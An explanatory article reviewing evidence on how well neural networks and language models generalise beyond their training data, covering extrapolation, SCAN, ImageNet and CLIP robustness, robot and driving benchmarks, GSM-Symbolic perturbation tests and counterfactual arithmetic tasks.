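# Do deep learning systems generalise and reason reliably, and what does the evidence say about near-term AGI?

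## What do generalisation, reasoning and AGI mean in this debate?

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that uses neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values. An algorithm tunes those values on examples until the network's outputs are close to the correct ones. Image recognition, machine translation and today's chatbots all use deep learning. Such a system is useful only if it generalises, meaning that it performs well on cases that were not in its training data, because users seldom give it the same examples it was trained on. Researchers have argued since the 1980s about how far neural networks generalise and whether this ever amounts to reasoning.

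The argument matters for claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly human breadth of ability, because such a machine would have to handle cases nobody prepared it for. AGI has no agreed definition, so a claim that it is near, or has arrived, means little until the speaker defines it.

### What training guarantees

Training starts from a sample of n cases, each an input x with its correct answer y. The engineers choose a loss function ℓ, which puts a number on how wrong an output is, and adjust the network f to make the average loss on the sample small:

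$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Statisticians call this average the empirical risk. As the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains, it stands in for the quantity that people actually care about, the expected loss over the whole population of cases. Write P for the training distribution, the range and frequency of cases from which the training data came, and Q for the distribution of cases that the system meets in use or in a test. The two expected errors are

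$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}[\ell(f(x),y)] \qquad R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

and the error in use breaks up as

$$R_Q(f) = \hat{R}(f) + [R_P(f) - \hat{R}(f)] + [R_Q(f) - R_P(f)]$$

Classical learning theory deals with the first bracket. If the training cases are independent draws from P, and there are enough of them for a function as flexible as f, the average on the sample comes close to the average over all of P. This covers cases outside the training data, provided they also come from P. The second bracket is zero when Q equals P. When Q differs from P, there is a distribution shift, and the test cases are out-of-distribution (OOD). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats this extra term as a property of the deployment that cannot be determined from the training run alone. More data from P shrinks the first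 bracket but may not shrink the second.

Generalising under a shift requires some assumption about how the test data differ from the training data. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) warns that minimising average training loss can fail severely under a shift, and that no model could generalise to test data with no resemblance to its training data. The term "out-of-distribution" therefore means little until researchers specify how the training and test data differ.

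Curve fitting illustrates the gap. Suppose someone fits a ReLU network, a common type of neural network whose output consists of joined straight pieces, to a thousand points of y = x² with x between 0 and 1, and the fit is excellent throughout that interval. Beyond x = 1, the network continues along its last straight piece. The slope there is about 2, so the network outputs roughly 5 at x = 3, where the correct value is 9. Nothing in the thousand points rules out 5, because infinitely many functions match x² between 0 and 1 but differ from it beyond 1.

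Real networks behave this way. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that the output of an idealised two-layer ReLU network approaches a straight line in every direction away from the origin. In experiments, they found that the output straightens almost immediately outside the training range. Their analysis also predicts that the network can extrapolate correctly at any distance if the true function is linear and the training data cover all directions. In *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018), networks trained to reproduce numbers between -5 and 5 were tested on numbers between -20 and 20. Their error rose steeply outside the training range, most of all in networks with sharply curved activation functions.

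Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained a network to fit x² between -3 and 3 using GELU, a smooth function common in language models. At x = 200, the network gave about 1,100 instead of 40,000. They conclude that a model generalises outside its training distribution only when what it computes has the same structure as the process that generated the data, but the fitted curves alone do not establish this. They also limit the runaway errors to networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation (internal rescaling), whereas a language model outputs probabilities, which cannot grow without limit. The curve is best taken as an illustration that a good fit within the training range does not guarantee accuracy outside it.

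### Four kinds of novelty

People who say that a model "fails on new problems", or copes with them, may mean quite different things. Addition problems can show how four of these meanings differ.

| What is new | Training cases | Test case |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Tom has 3 apples and buys 4 more | Aisha has 6 stamps and buys 2 more |
| Length | Sums of three-digit numbers | A sum of twenty-digit numbers |
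| Combination of known parts | Sums in ordinary digits; conversion of Roman numerals | A sum in Roman numerals |
| Rules | Ordinary sums | "Let a # b mean twice a, minus b. What is 5 # 3?" |

When a problem has a new surface, a greater length or a new combination of elements, the old rules still determine the right answer, and anyone who had mastered them would need nothing more. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, defines covariate shift this way, as a change in how often different inputs appear while the relation between input and answer stays the same. New rules change that relation, and the system has to learn the new one from the question or from a few examples. Researchers use "robustness" to mean keeping performance when the input changes in ways that should not matter or that make the task only slightly different, and coping with changes of surface is the main part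 of it.

Success with one kind of novelty is weak evidence of success with another. A model can solve a word problem when apples are changed to stamps and still fail when the numbers have twenty digits. The kinds also overlap in practice, since a longer problem usually contains new combinations too. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a problem is new to a system trained on much of the public internet, because the training data may include test problems or close copies of them, a defect known as contamination.

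### From text prediction to reasoning models

A large language model (LLM) begins as a network that predicts text. An algorithm goes through an enormous body of writing and adjusts the network to raise the probability of each next fragment of a word. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant, so developers train it further on instructions paired with good replies and on human judgements of which reply is better. Researchers then noticed that such models do better on multi-step problems when they write out intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before the answer. A reasoning model is an LLM that developers have trained, mostly by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), to write a long chain of thought before answering. The central technique is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model produces many attempts at a problem,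 an automatic check accepts or rejects each answer, for instance by comparing a final number or running a program, and the algorithm makes the text that led to accepted answers more likely. Basic RLVR checks only the answer, so a faulty chain of thought that happens to end in the right number gets the same reward as a sound one.

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The score depends on both the model and the harness, the software that controls what the model sees, what it can remember and which tools it has during a test. A model with a calculator and a notebook is in effect a different system from the same model without them.

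### Two senses of "reasoning"

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) describes human reasoning broadly, as the ability to draw conclusions and make decisions from available knowledge. The debate about machines needs a more precise definition. On a loose definition, a system reasons if it reaches right answers across a class of problems. On a stricter one, it must reach them by a procedure that is valid for the whole class, just as adding by carrying digits works for whole numbers of any length.

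It is possible to get every answer on a test right using an invalid method. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by striking out the sixes correctly gets 1/4. The trick also works on 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98, so the pupil would get full marks on a test of those four fractions. On 13/39 it gives 1/9 instead of 1/3. Many procedures, including plain memory, can produce any finite set of right answers, and they can be distinguished by score only if the test includes cases where their answers differ. Rocha and colleagues cite an example from ARC-AGI, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles, in which models that produced the correct grid frequently failed the intermediate steps that should have led to it.

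The procedure a system uses matters because a valid one gives us reason to expect right answers on cases nobody has tested. It may not matter for a task whose cases closely resemble the tested ones. This is also why Song and colleagues separate outright failure from apparently adequate performance that fails under minor variations. The second kind of failure suggests that the earlier right answers came from something narrower than the general method. They leave open whether LLMs use a human-like procedure, which is a slightly different question from whether the procedure is valid. A pocket calculator, for example, adds by a valid method that is nothing like a person's.

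### Where the dispute began

The debate was originally about the human mind. In the 1980s connectionists, researchers who modelled thought with networks of simple connected units, challenged the older view that the mind works by manipulating symbols. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn defended the older view in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* with the systematicity argument. Any native speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who had learned English from an enormous phrase book might be able to say only one of these, because each entry can be learned without the others. If people build both sentences, and both thoughts, from the same parts by the same rules, that explains why the two abilities go together. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that connectionist networks had no such parts and learned from the statistics of their experience, which left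 the link between the abilities unexplained. They granted that a network could be wired up to run a symbol-manipulating machine, but argued that the explanation would then lie in the symbols rather than the network.

Fodor and Pylyshyn relied less on a bolder argument, which starts from the premise that a person can in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences, because leading connectionists rejected that premise. People do get lost in sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that a person can have a sound method but too little memory to carry it out, and that people improve when they have more time or pencil and paper. By the same reasoning, a machine's mistakes on long problems do not by themselves show that it lacks a valid procedure. Connectionists built models to meet the challenge, but *On being systematically connectionist*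 (1994) judged it generally unclear whether those models had done so.

In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) trained small networks to copy ten-digit binary numbers. They learned the task when trained on all 1,024 numbers. When trained only on the even numbers, which end in 0, they failed on odd ones. Given a string of ones, for example, they changed the last digit to 0. Adding layers or units, or changing the order of the examples, did not help. Adults whom Marcus asked informally about a five-digit version copied the final 1 without trouble. He allowed that the network's output was a reasonable induction, since no correct output in training had ended in 1. The networks failed because training adjusted the connections to each output unit separately, so nothing learned about the first nine positions carried over to the tenth.

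Marcus limited his claim to the network designs popular at the time. *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018) revisited the task and found that a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position, does generalise to the odd numbers. But the designer built in the assumption that all positions are alike, so the network did not have to learn it.

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, asked the same question about recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word and at the time dominated machine translation. Their test, SCAN, is a miniature language of 20,910 commands made from 13 words. Each command has exactly one correct sequence of actions; "jump left", for example, means turn left, then jump. When they trained networks on a random 80% of the commands, the best one got 99.8% of the rest right, and training on only 4% was enough for about 93%.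 After training on commands that need at most 22 actions, however, the best score on longer ones was 20.8%. It rose to 60.2% when the experimenters supplied the correct length of the answer, so stopping at the wrong point explained part of the failure, but much of it remained. In the hardest test, the training data contained "jump" only as a command on its own, but included "walk", "run" and "look" in all their combinations. The best network then scored 1.2% on commands such as "jump twice".

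The same test with "turn left" in place of "jump" gave 90.3% accuracy, apparently because many other training commands, such as "walk left", also involve turning left. In a representative run of the network that Lake and Baroni examined most closely, all 45 mistakes were on two-part commands in which one part was plain "turn left" or "turn left thrice". The network got "jump right and turn left twice" right but "jump right and turn left" wrong. It is hard to describe a procedure valid for the whole language that would produce this pattern.

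Lake and Baroni conceded that a network in the "jump" test might lack any evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. When they added 32 combined "jump" commands to the training data, accuracy on the remaining ones reached 88.4%. A follow-up, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), used only words that had already appeared in combination in the training data, and still confirmed the original conclusion. But *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) found that SCAN does not always capture the generalisation it was meant to test, and that networks that do well on it may do badly on the reverse task of turning actions back into commands.

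These older networks were small, and the SCAN networks learned only from the toy language. A current LLM has processed text that uses "jump" in many different constructions, so the same test would no longer isolate a new combination. The older networks' scores are not direct evidence about a reasoning model of 2026. The method is still useful, because the experimenter keeps the rules fixed, decides exactly how the test cases will differ from the training cases, and studies the errors along with the score.

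## How well do trained networks cope with data unlike their training data?

Researchers first measured this on a large scale in image recognition, where almost everyone used the same benchmark, ImageNet. It is a collection of photographs, many of them from the photo-sharing site Flickr, in 1,000 categories such as "payphone" and "rocking chair". The standard version has about 1.2 million training images. By 2018 the best networks labelled more than 80% of the test images correctly. But developers had been comparing models on those same test images for years, so it was unclear how accurate the models would be on new photographs.

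### A second ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They collected 10,000 photographs that Flickr users had uploaded in about the same period, and gave paid annotators the original instructions. Every model did worse on the new photographs, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

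One possible explanation was that developers had tuned their models to the quirks of the old test images. The newest models, which had the most tuning behind them, should then have lost the most, but they tended to lose less. Across all the models, the two scores (in per cent) lay close to a straight line:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2$$

Each point gained on the old test therefore brought slightly more than one point on the new one, and the ranking of the models barely changed. Chance could not explain the drop either, since the random error on 10,000 images is about one point. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, and could reproduce the original scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidates. An unintended difference in how the photographs were chosen had lowered the networks' accuracy by about as much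 as five years of progress had raised it. People do not seem to have the same trouble, since they score about equally well on both sets.

Networks often fail under a distribution shift because they have learned a different rule from the one their designers intended. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call a rule a shortcut if it works on test cases from the training distribution but fails on cases from elsewhere. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have told them apart in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. It learned to use position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout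 but dropped to random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the sixes gets the right answer with the wrong rule, and only fractions for which the wrong and correct rules give different answers can reveal the mistake. Networks also learn shortcuts that fail on new cases. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions on how common pneumonia was there. It did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

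### Separating robustness from accuracy

Suppose that one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% under a shift, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on both tests but loses far more. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use this example to argue that accuracy under a shift is a poor measure of robustness by itself, because models that do better on the ordinary test usually do better on the shifted one too. They proposed comparing each model with what its ordinary accuracy would lead us to expect:

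$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test, and acc₂ is its accuracy under the shift. The function β is a line fitted to the scores of ordinary models, which predicts accuracy under the shift from standard accuracy. Effective robustness, ρ, is acc₂ minus β(acc₁). A typical model has a ρ of about zero, which means it still loses about as much accuracy under the shift as ordinary models with the same standard accuracy.

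Recht's line can serve as β in a worked example. Taori and colleagues fitted their β on a rescaled axis, so their values differ slightly. The second and third models in the table are versions of CLIP, a network that OpenAI released in 2021.

| Model | Old ImageNet test | Predicted on new test | Actual on new test | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model in Recht's study | 82.9 | 71.8 | 72.2 | +0.4 |
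| CLIP, no ImageNet training | 76.2 | 64.4 | 70.1 | +5.7 |
| CLIP, adapted to ImageNet | 85.4 | 74.6 | 75.9 | +1.3 |

Before CLIP, large positive values were rare. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions and found that most robustness techniques did not help on naturally different photographs. Many of those techniques targeted artificial changes such as added noise, and success against these only weakly predicted success on natural shifts. Only training on larger and more varied data helped across several natural shifts. Even then, the better models gained only about one or two points, and one network trained on 300 million images fell slightly below the line.

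### What made CLIP robust?

CLIP learned from 400 million images paired with text from the web. Training makes the network's numerical representation of an image more similar to that of its own text and less similar to those of other texts. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a payphone" and picks the closest match, so it needs no training on ImageNet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reported that it closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under natural shifts. Most of this advantage disappeared when the developers adapted CLIP to ImageNet. Its ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 percentage points, while its average accuracy under shift fell slightly.

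Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested whether CLIP was robust because learning from language had given it a better grasp of what objects are, as many people supposed. CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once, so they isolated the effect of language by recovering the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network on the photographs with their captions and another on the same photographs with plain category labels. The two networks were about equally robust, and neither came close to OpenAI's CLIP.

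Fang and colleagues ran a second experiment on about 15 million captioned photographs from a more varied Flickr collection. A network trained first on the images alone, then on category names picked out of a small share of the captions, reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under distribution shift. A CLIP model trained on all the captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%. CLIP's training objective and the wording of its text prompts also made no difference to robustness. Earlier work had shown that training on a random subset of the images lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, so the size of the training set alone can't explain CLIP's robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that this robustness came almost entirely from the training distribution.

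Training on varied data might help a network learn something general that carries over to unfamiliar kinds of image, or the data might simply include those kinds already. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) separated these two explanations for drawings, paintings and other renditions, a standard test of generalisation for networks trained on photographs. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand, trained a classifier to tell photographs from renditions, and used it to filter a web collection of 200 million images down to 57 million, almost all of them photographs. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on this set and on others of the same size, and tested them on cleaned benchmarks.

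| Training set (57 million images) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When CLIP was trained without renditions, such as drawings, its accuracy on them fell by more than half. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so there is no sign in that range that adding photographs would make up for the missing drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues describe CLIP's apparent skill on unfamiliar styles as largely an illusion.

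The result is a little less bleak than that word suggests. A score of 17.8% is far above chance on tests with hundreds of categories, and models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given score. The photographs-only model was also as robust as ordinary CLIP on shifts between types of photograph, so contamination with drawings does not explain the 5.7 points in the worked example. The variety of the photographs may explain them, but it remains unclear whether that variety taught the network something general or merely covered more of the test cases.

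CLIP's developers reported that it correctly read only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, fewer than a simple statistical model working on raw pixels, and that almost nothing in its training data resembled those digits. They thought CLIP did little to fix the underlying brittleness of deep learning, and that it relied on the hope that, with enough data, nothing would be out-of-distribution.

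### Where image recognition stands now

Newer models are trained on so much of the web that the old tests have lost much of their meaning, since blurred and compressed photographs are common in the training data. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore invented six distortions that should be rare anywhere. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another cuts it into bent vertical lines. They tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and compared them with 19 people who had 2.5 seconds to look at each image and chose among 16 categories.

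The best models matched the best human observer on three of the distortions and clearly beat that observer on the other three. A few years earlier, people did far better than models on tests of this sort. People still beat every model on the most severe vertical-line distortion. The models and people mostly made mistakes on different images, which suggests that the models recognise objects differently from people.

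This is good evidence that large vision models cope with some changes they were not prepared for. It is less direct than the evidence on drawings, because Li and colleagues did not control the models' training data. They used measures of similarity to web images, and how poorly the models performed on the distortions, to infer that the distortions were new. Comparing the best model in each condition with the best person also gives an optimistic picture of any one model. A large network that got 99.8% right on undistorted images averaged 45.2% on the mosaics and 24.6% on pictures covered with stickers, although the experimenters deliberately made the strongest distortions almost impossible.

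Ordinary changes to an image can still reduce accuracy. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine common kinds of edit, including compression and brightness changes. They found that the models' internal representations were generally not robust to these edits, and that the edits lowered accuracy in applications built on the models.

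### Does passing one test predict passing another?

The results so far suggest that robustness depends heavily on which shift a test applies. If so, a good score on one OOD test is weak evidence that a model will do well on another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, examined this directly for language models. They used natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and judges whether the second follows from the first. They trained models further on examples from one dataset and tested them on seven others.

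Comparing raw scores would be misleading, because a model that gets better at the task tends to improve on every test. The researchers therefore saved copies of each model throughout its training and predicted each copy's score on every OOD test from its score on the original dataset. They then compared the differences between actual and predicted scores, a measure similar to effective robustness. Copies that beat the prediction on one test were sometimes more likely to beat it on another, and sometimes less likely. The same two tests could be positively related for one model and negatively for another. Neither larger models nor a different training set produced a clear pattern.

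In a preprint, Boglioni and colleagues gave two models 128 training examples each from a dataset called SNLI. Random guessing would score 50% throughout.

| Test | OPT (30 billion parameters) | OLMo 2 (32 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, same source as the training examples | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

On MNLI alone, both models appear to generalise well. On SciTail alone, OPT appears much better than the other model, but on PAWS, which uses pairs of sentences with nearly the same words, OPT appears no better than chance.

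The study covers one task and fairly small models, none of them a current reasoning model, and some of the test data may have appeared in the original training text. We therefore can't assume that frontier models show the same irregularity. But the study does give reason to ask for more evidence when someone calls a model robust based on a single test.

### Robot arms

A robot's mistakes affect its later inputs, unlike an image classifier's. If an arm reaches slightly too far, the next camera image is less like the ones in its training data, and errors can build up. Many current robots run on vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Researchers often test them in simulation on LIBERO, a set of household-style tasks, where good models now succeed more than 90% of the time.

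Two studies from October 2025 questioned what those scores mean. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) concluded that they largely reflect memorised links between scenes and movements, with little understanding of the instructions. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) made controlled changes to the object layout, camera viewpoint, robot's starting position, instruction wording, lighting, background and image noise. OpenVLA, an openly available model, succeeded in only 15.6% of the altered tasks, and in fewer than 1% when the camera had moved. An improved version, OpenVLA-OFT, managed 69.6% overall. It succeeded in 93.3% of tasks with a new background, but in only 31.9% when the arm started from a different position.

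OpenVLA-OFT also scored 79.5% with altered instructions, but a policy could score well by ignoring the instruction and repeating what it had always done in that scene, as long as the task stayed the same. The finding of memorised movements makes this a serious possibility. A more informative test would keep the scene and instruct the policy to do a different task.

Newer systems do much better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a success rate of 87.8% on the altered tasks for its own model, against 85.7% for π0.5, the strongest competitor it tested. With a changed starting position, the new model succeeded 96.2% of the time, while OpenVLA-OFT had succeeded only one time in three. If these figures hold up, a weakness that looked fundamental in 2025 had largely disappeared a year later, at least in simulation. Changed viewpoints and large rearrangements of the objects remain difficult.

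The remaining gap is also larger than it looks, because the new model fails on 1.8% of the original tasks but 12.2% of the altered ones, nearly seven times as often. This comparison is more relevant for a machine that has to work unattended in someone's kitchen. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a benchmark published in November, likewise measures how far each policy falls from its own performance under normal conditions.

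### Driverless cars

In November 2026, after an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis completed with the company's model Claude, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, objected that there is still no Level 5 autonomous driving. In a post that NDTV (2026) reported, he wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while companies have billions of hours of training data.

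Level 5, the top of the scale engineers use for automated driving, means a car can drive itself anywhere and in any conditions a human driver could manage. Driverless taxis operate at Level 4, which also needs nobody at the wheel but covers only certain areas and conditions. The difference is similar to that between performing well on data like the training data and generalising beyond it.

Some of those who answered LeCun thought the label irrelevant because, they said, cars that drive better than people already carry paying passengers. Waymo publishes comparisons between its cars' crash rates and those of human drivers in the places where it operates, which is the right evidence for judging whether the cars are safe there. City streets also produce situations every day that no engineer planned for, so a good record over many millions of miles shows some ability to handle novelty. It doesn't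 show how the same cars would perform in a town or climate outside the service area, which is what LeCun's remark was about.

Another reply was that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, which is a fair objection to counting only the 20 hours. A learner driver already knows how objects move, what a pedestrian is likely to do and what a road is for, and only has to learn to apply this knowledge using a steering wheel and pedals. By the same reasoning, CLIP's 400 million training images should count as prior experience when it classifies a photograph without any ImageNet training.

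However, the reply does not remove the gap. Seventeen years contain about 100,000 waking hours, hardly any of which the teenager spent driving, and a billion hours is 10,000 times as many. The comparison is rough, since LeCun gave no source for his figure and a child also starts with whatever evolution has built into the brain. A teenager with 20 hours of practice also would not meet the safety standard that regulators and the public apply to driverless cars, and companies use much of their data to make rare accidents even rarer. LeCun's argument is therefore stronger as a claim about how much experience machines need to learn a skill than about how well they can eventually perform it.

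## Do language models still solve a problem when its wording or numbers change?

A language model that has mastered a method should score equally well on problems that need the same steps. Researchers test this by altering a problem while trying to keep its structure and difficulty the same, then comparing the model's scores on both versions. A drop suggests that the model relied partly on something narrower than the method, such as memory of a published question. That inference fails if the altered problem is harder, or if the test had so few questions that chance could explain the drop. Critics have raised both objections against the best-known tests.

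### New names and numbers

GSM8K is a benchmark of more than 8,000 school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. In one, a child has 62 toys, made up of 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and some bouncy balls, and the model has to work out that there are 14 balls. Because GSM8K is public and popular, models may have seen its questions in training. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) therefore turned 100 of the questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each one 50 times.

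Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, and 22 scored lower on the new versions of the questions than on the originals. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, fell from 87.0% to 79.1%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 95.0% to 94.9%. Scores also varied across the 50 sets of new questions, by more than 12 points for Gemma. The researchers suggested that LLMs try to reproduce solution steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

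The statistics behind this were weak, as Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, pointed out. If a model can solve a share p of all questions of some kind, its score on n of them has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With p = 0.9 and n = 100, this is 0.03, so a model with a true accuracy of 90% will often score 87% or 93%. For Gemma's 79.1%, the formula gives about 4.1 points, while its scores on the 50 sets had a standard deviation of 3.0 points. Chance alone would produce more variation than that if every question were equally hard, so the variation needs no other explanation.

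Average scores may also have dropped because the new numbers were often larger. The toy template allows between 85 and 200 bouncy balls, so it can't generate the original question, which has 14. Ivanova and colleagues estimated how often two small models would get all the arithmetic in this template right. For Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. This 4.5-point gap is nearly as large as the model's 5.9-point drop on the benchmark. For Llama 3 8B, however, the larger numbers changed the estimate by less than one point.

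Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that someone who understands a school problem should get it right every time, so it makes little sense to treat each answer as a draw with some chance of success, as the critics did. They conceded that their results would not be statistically significant under the critics' assumptions. Their reply is most convincing for versions in which only the names change, since a new name cannot make the arithmetic harder. Gemma still got some of these versions wrong after solving the original problem.

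A later re-analysis supports much of the criticism. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 of the open models, using a statistical method that allows for some questions being harder than others. Only 8 models showed a significant change. The numbers in the new questions were indeed larger overall, and accounting for this removed the effect in four of those 8. Phi-2 had no significant drop when it could write a short program to do the calculation, which suggests that its problem was arithmetic. Only two models showed a change for which they found no explanation other than reliance on learned patterns.

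One hundred templates are too few to reveal small effects, so a model whose drop was not statistically significant may still have a weakness. All 20 models were small and old. But the experiment gives little support to the general claim that LLMs cannot reason.

### An irrelevant clause

The same researchers also added a clause that looks relevant but should not affect the answer. In their example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Llama 3 8B and o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

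| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

These drops are far too large to be due to chance. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause did not help much.

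Deciding which answers were really wrong is harder. People normally mention a fact because it matters, so a reader might reasonably conclude that the small kiwis don't count. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not give the questions to people, who might have made the same assumption. Some mistakes are hard to excuse this way. In another question, Liam buys school supplies at stated prices, and the model has to work out what he should pay now. It is also told that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90.

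*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, re-ran this test in March on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released the questions with irrelevant clauses, so the new experiment used Opus to write 945 new ones. Scores fell about as much as in 2024. The experiment then used GPT-5.5, a model from another company, to check whether each added clause was irrelevant, and only 117 passed. On those 117 questions, scores fell by at most 2 points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

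This result reflects the choice of questions, not progress since 2024. GPT-4o was one of the models that failed the original test, and it also did well on the approved questions. However, the language model that filtered the questions may have approved mainly the clauses that language models can easily ignore. A second model doing the same check approved 36% of the questions instead of 12%, although the drops on its selection were also indistinguishable from zero. With 117 questions, the test could also miss a real drop of a few points. The re-test casts doubt on whether the original scores measured a failure to reason, but settling the matter would require people to judge the clauses and answer the questions themselves.

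Song and colleagues note that LLMs share several human biases in how they handle information. Irrelevant details distract them, and they can give different answers to logically equivalent wordings of a question. Song and colleagues trace part of this to the human writing in the training data. A mistake that people also make is still a mistake, but it is poor evidence that machines lack an ability people have.

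### Familiar methods under unfamiliar rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed the rules of a task instead of its names or numbers, and called the results counterfactual tasks. One is addition in base 9, which has no digit 9, so the number after 8 is written 10. In base 9, 46 + 35 is 82 instead of the usual 81, because 6 + 5 makes eleven, which is one nine plus two, giving a 2 in the last place and a 1 to carry. The method is the same as in school arithmetic, but memorised ordinary sums give the wrong answer.

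The table shows how GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, scored on five of their eleven tasks when told to think step by step.

| Task | Changed rule | Usual score | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Predicting a program's output | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |
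| Locating objects by compass direction | North and south trade places | 98.0% | 71.0% |
| Fingering guitar chords | Lowest string tuned down to D | 42.5% | 25.8% |

Each addition score comes from 1,000 sums and has a standard error of at most about 1.5 points, so small samples are not the problem, at least for addition. GPT-4 had not simply missed the instruction either, because it was right 90% of the time when Wu and colleagues asked it for the next number after a given one in base 9.

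The researchers acknowledged that base 9 might be harder, for example because its sums have slightly more digits on average. By that reasoning, base 8 should be at least as hard, but GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8. After a single worked example, it scored 97.3% in base 8 and only 48.1% in base 9. Base 8 is more common in text because programmers use it, and this explains the difference much better than difficulty does.

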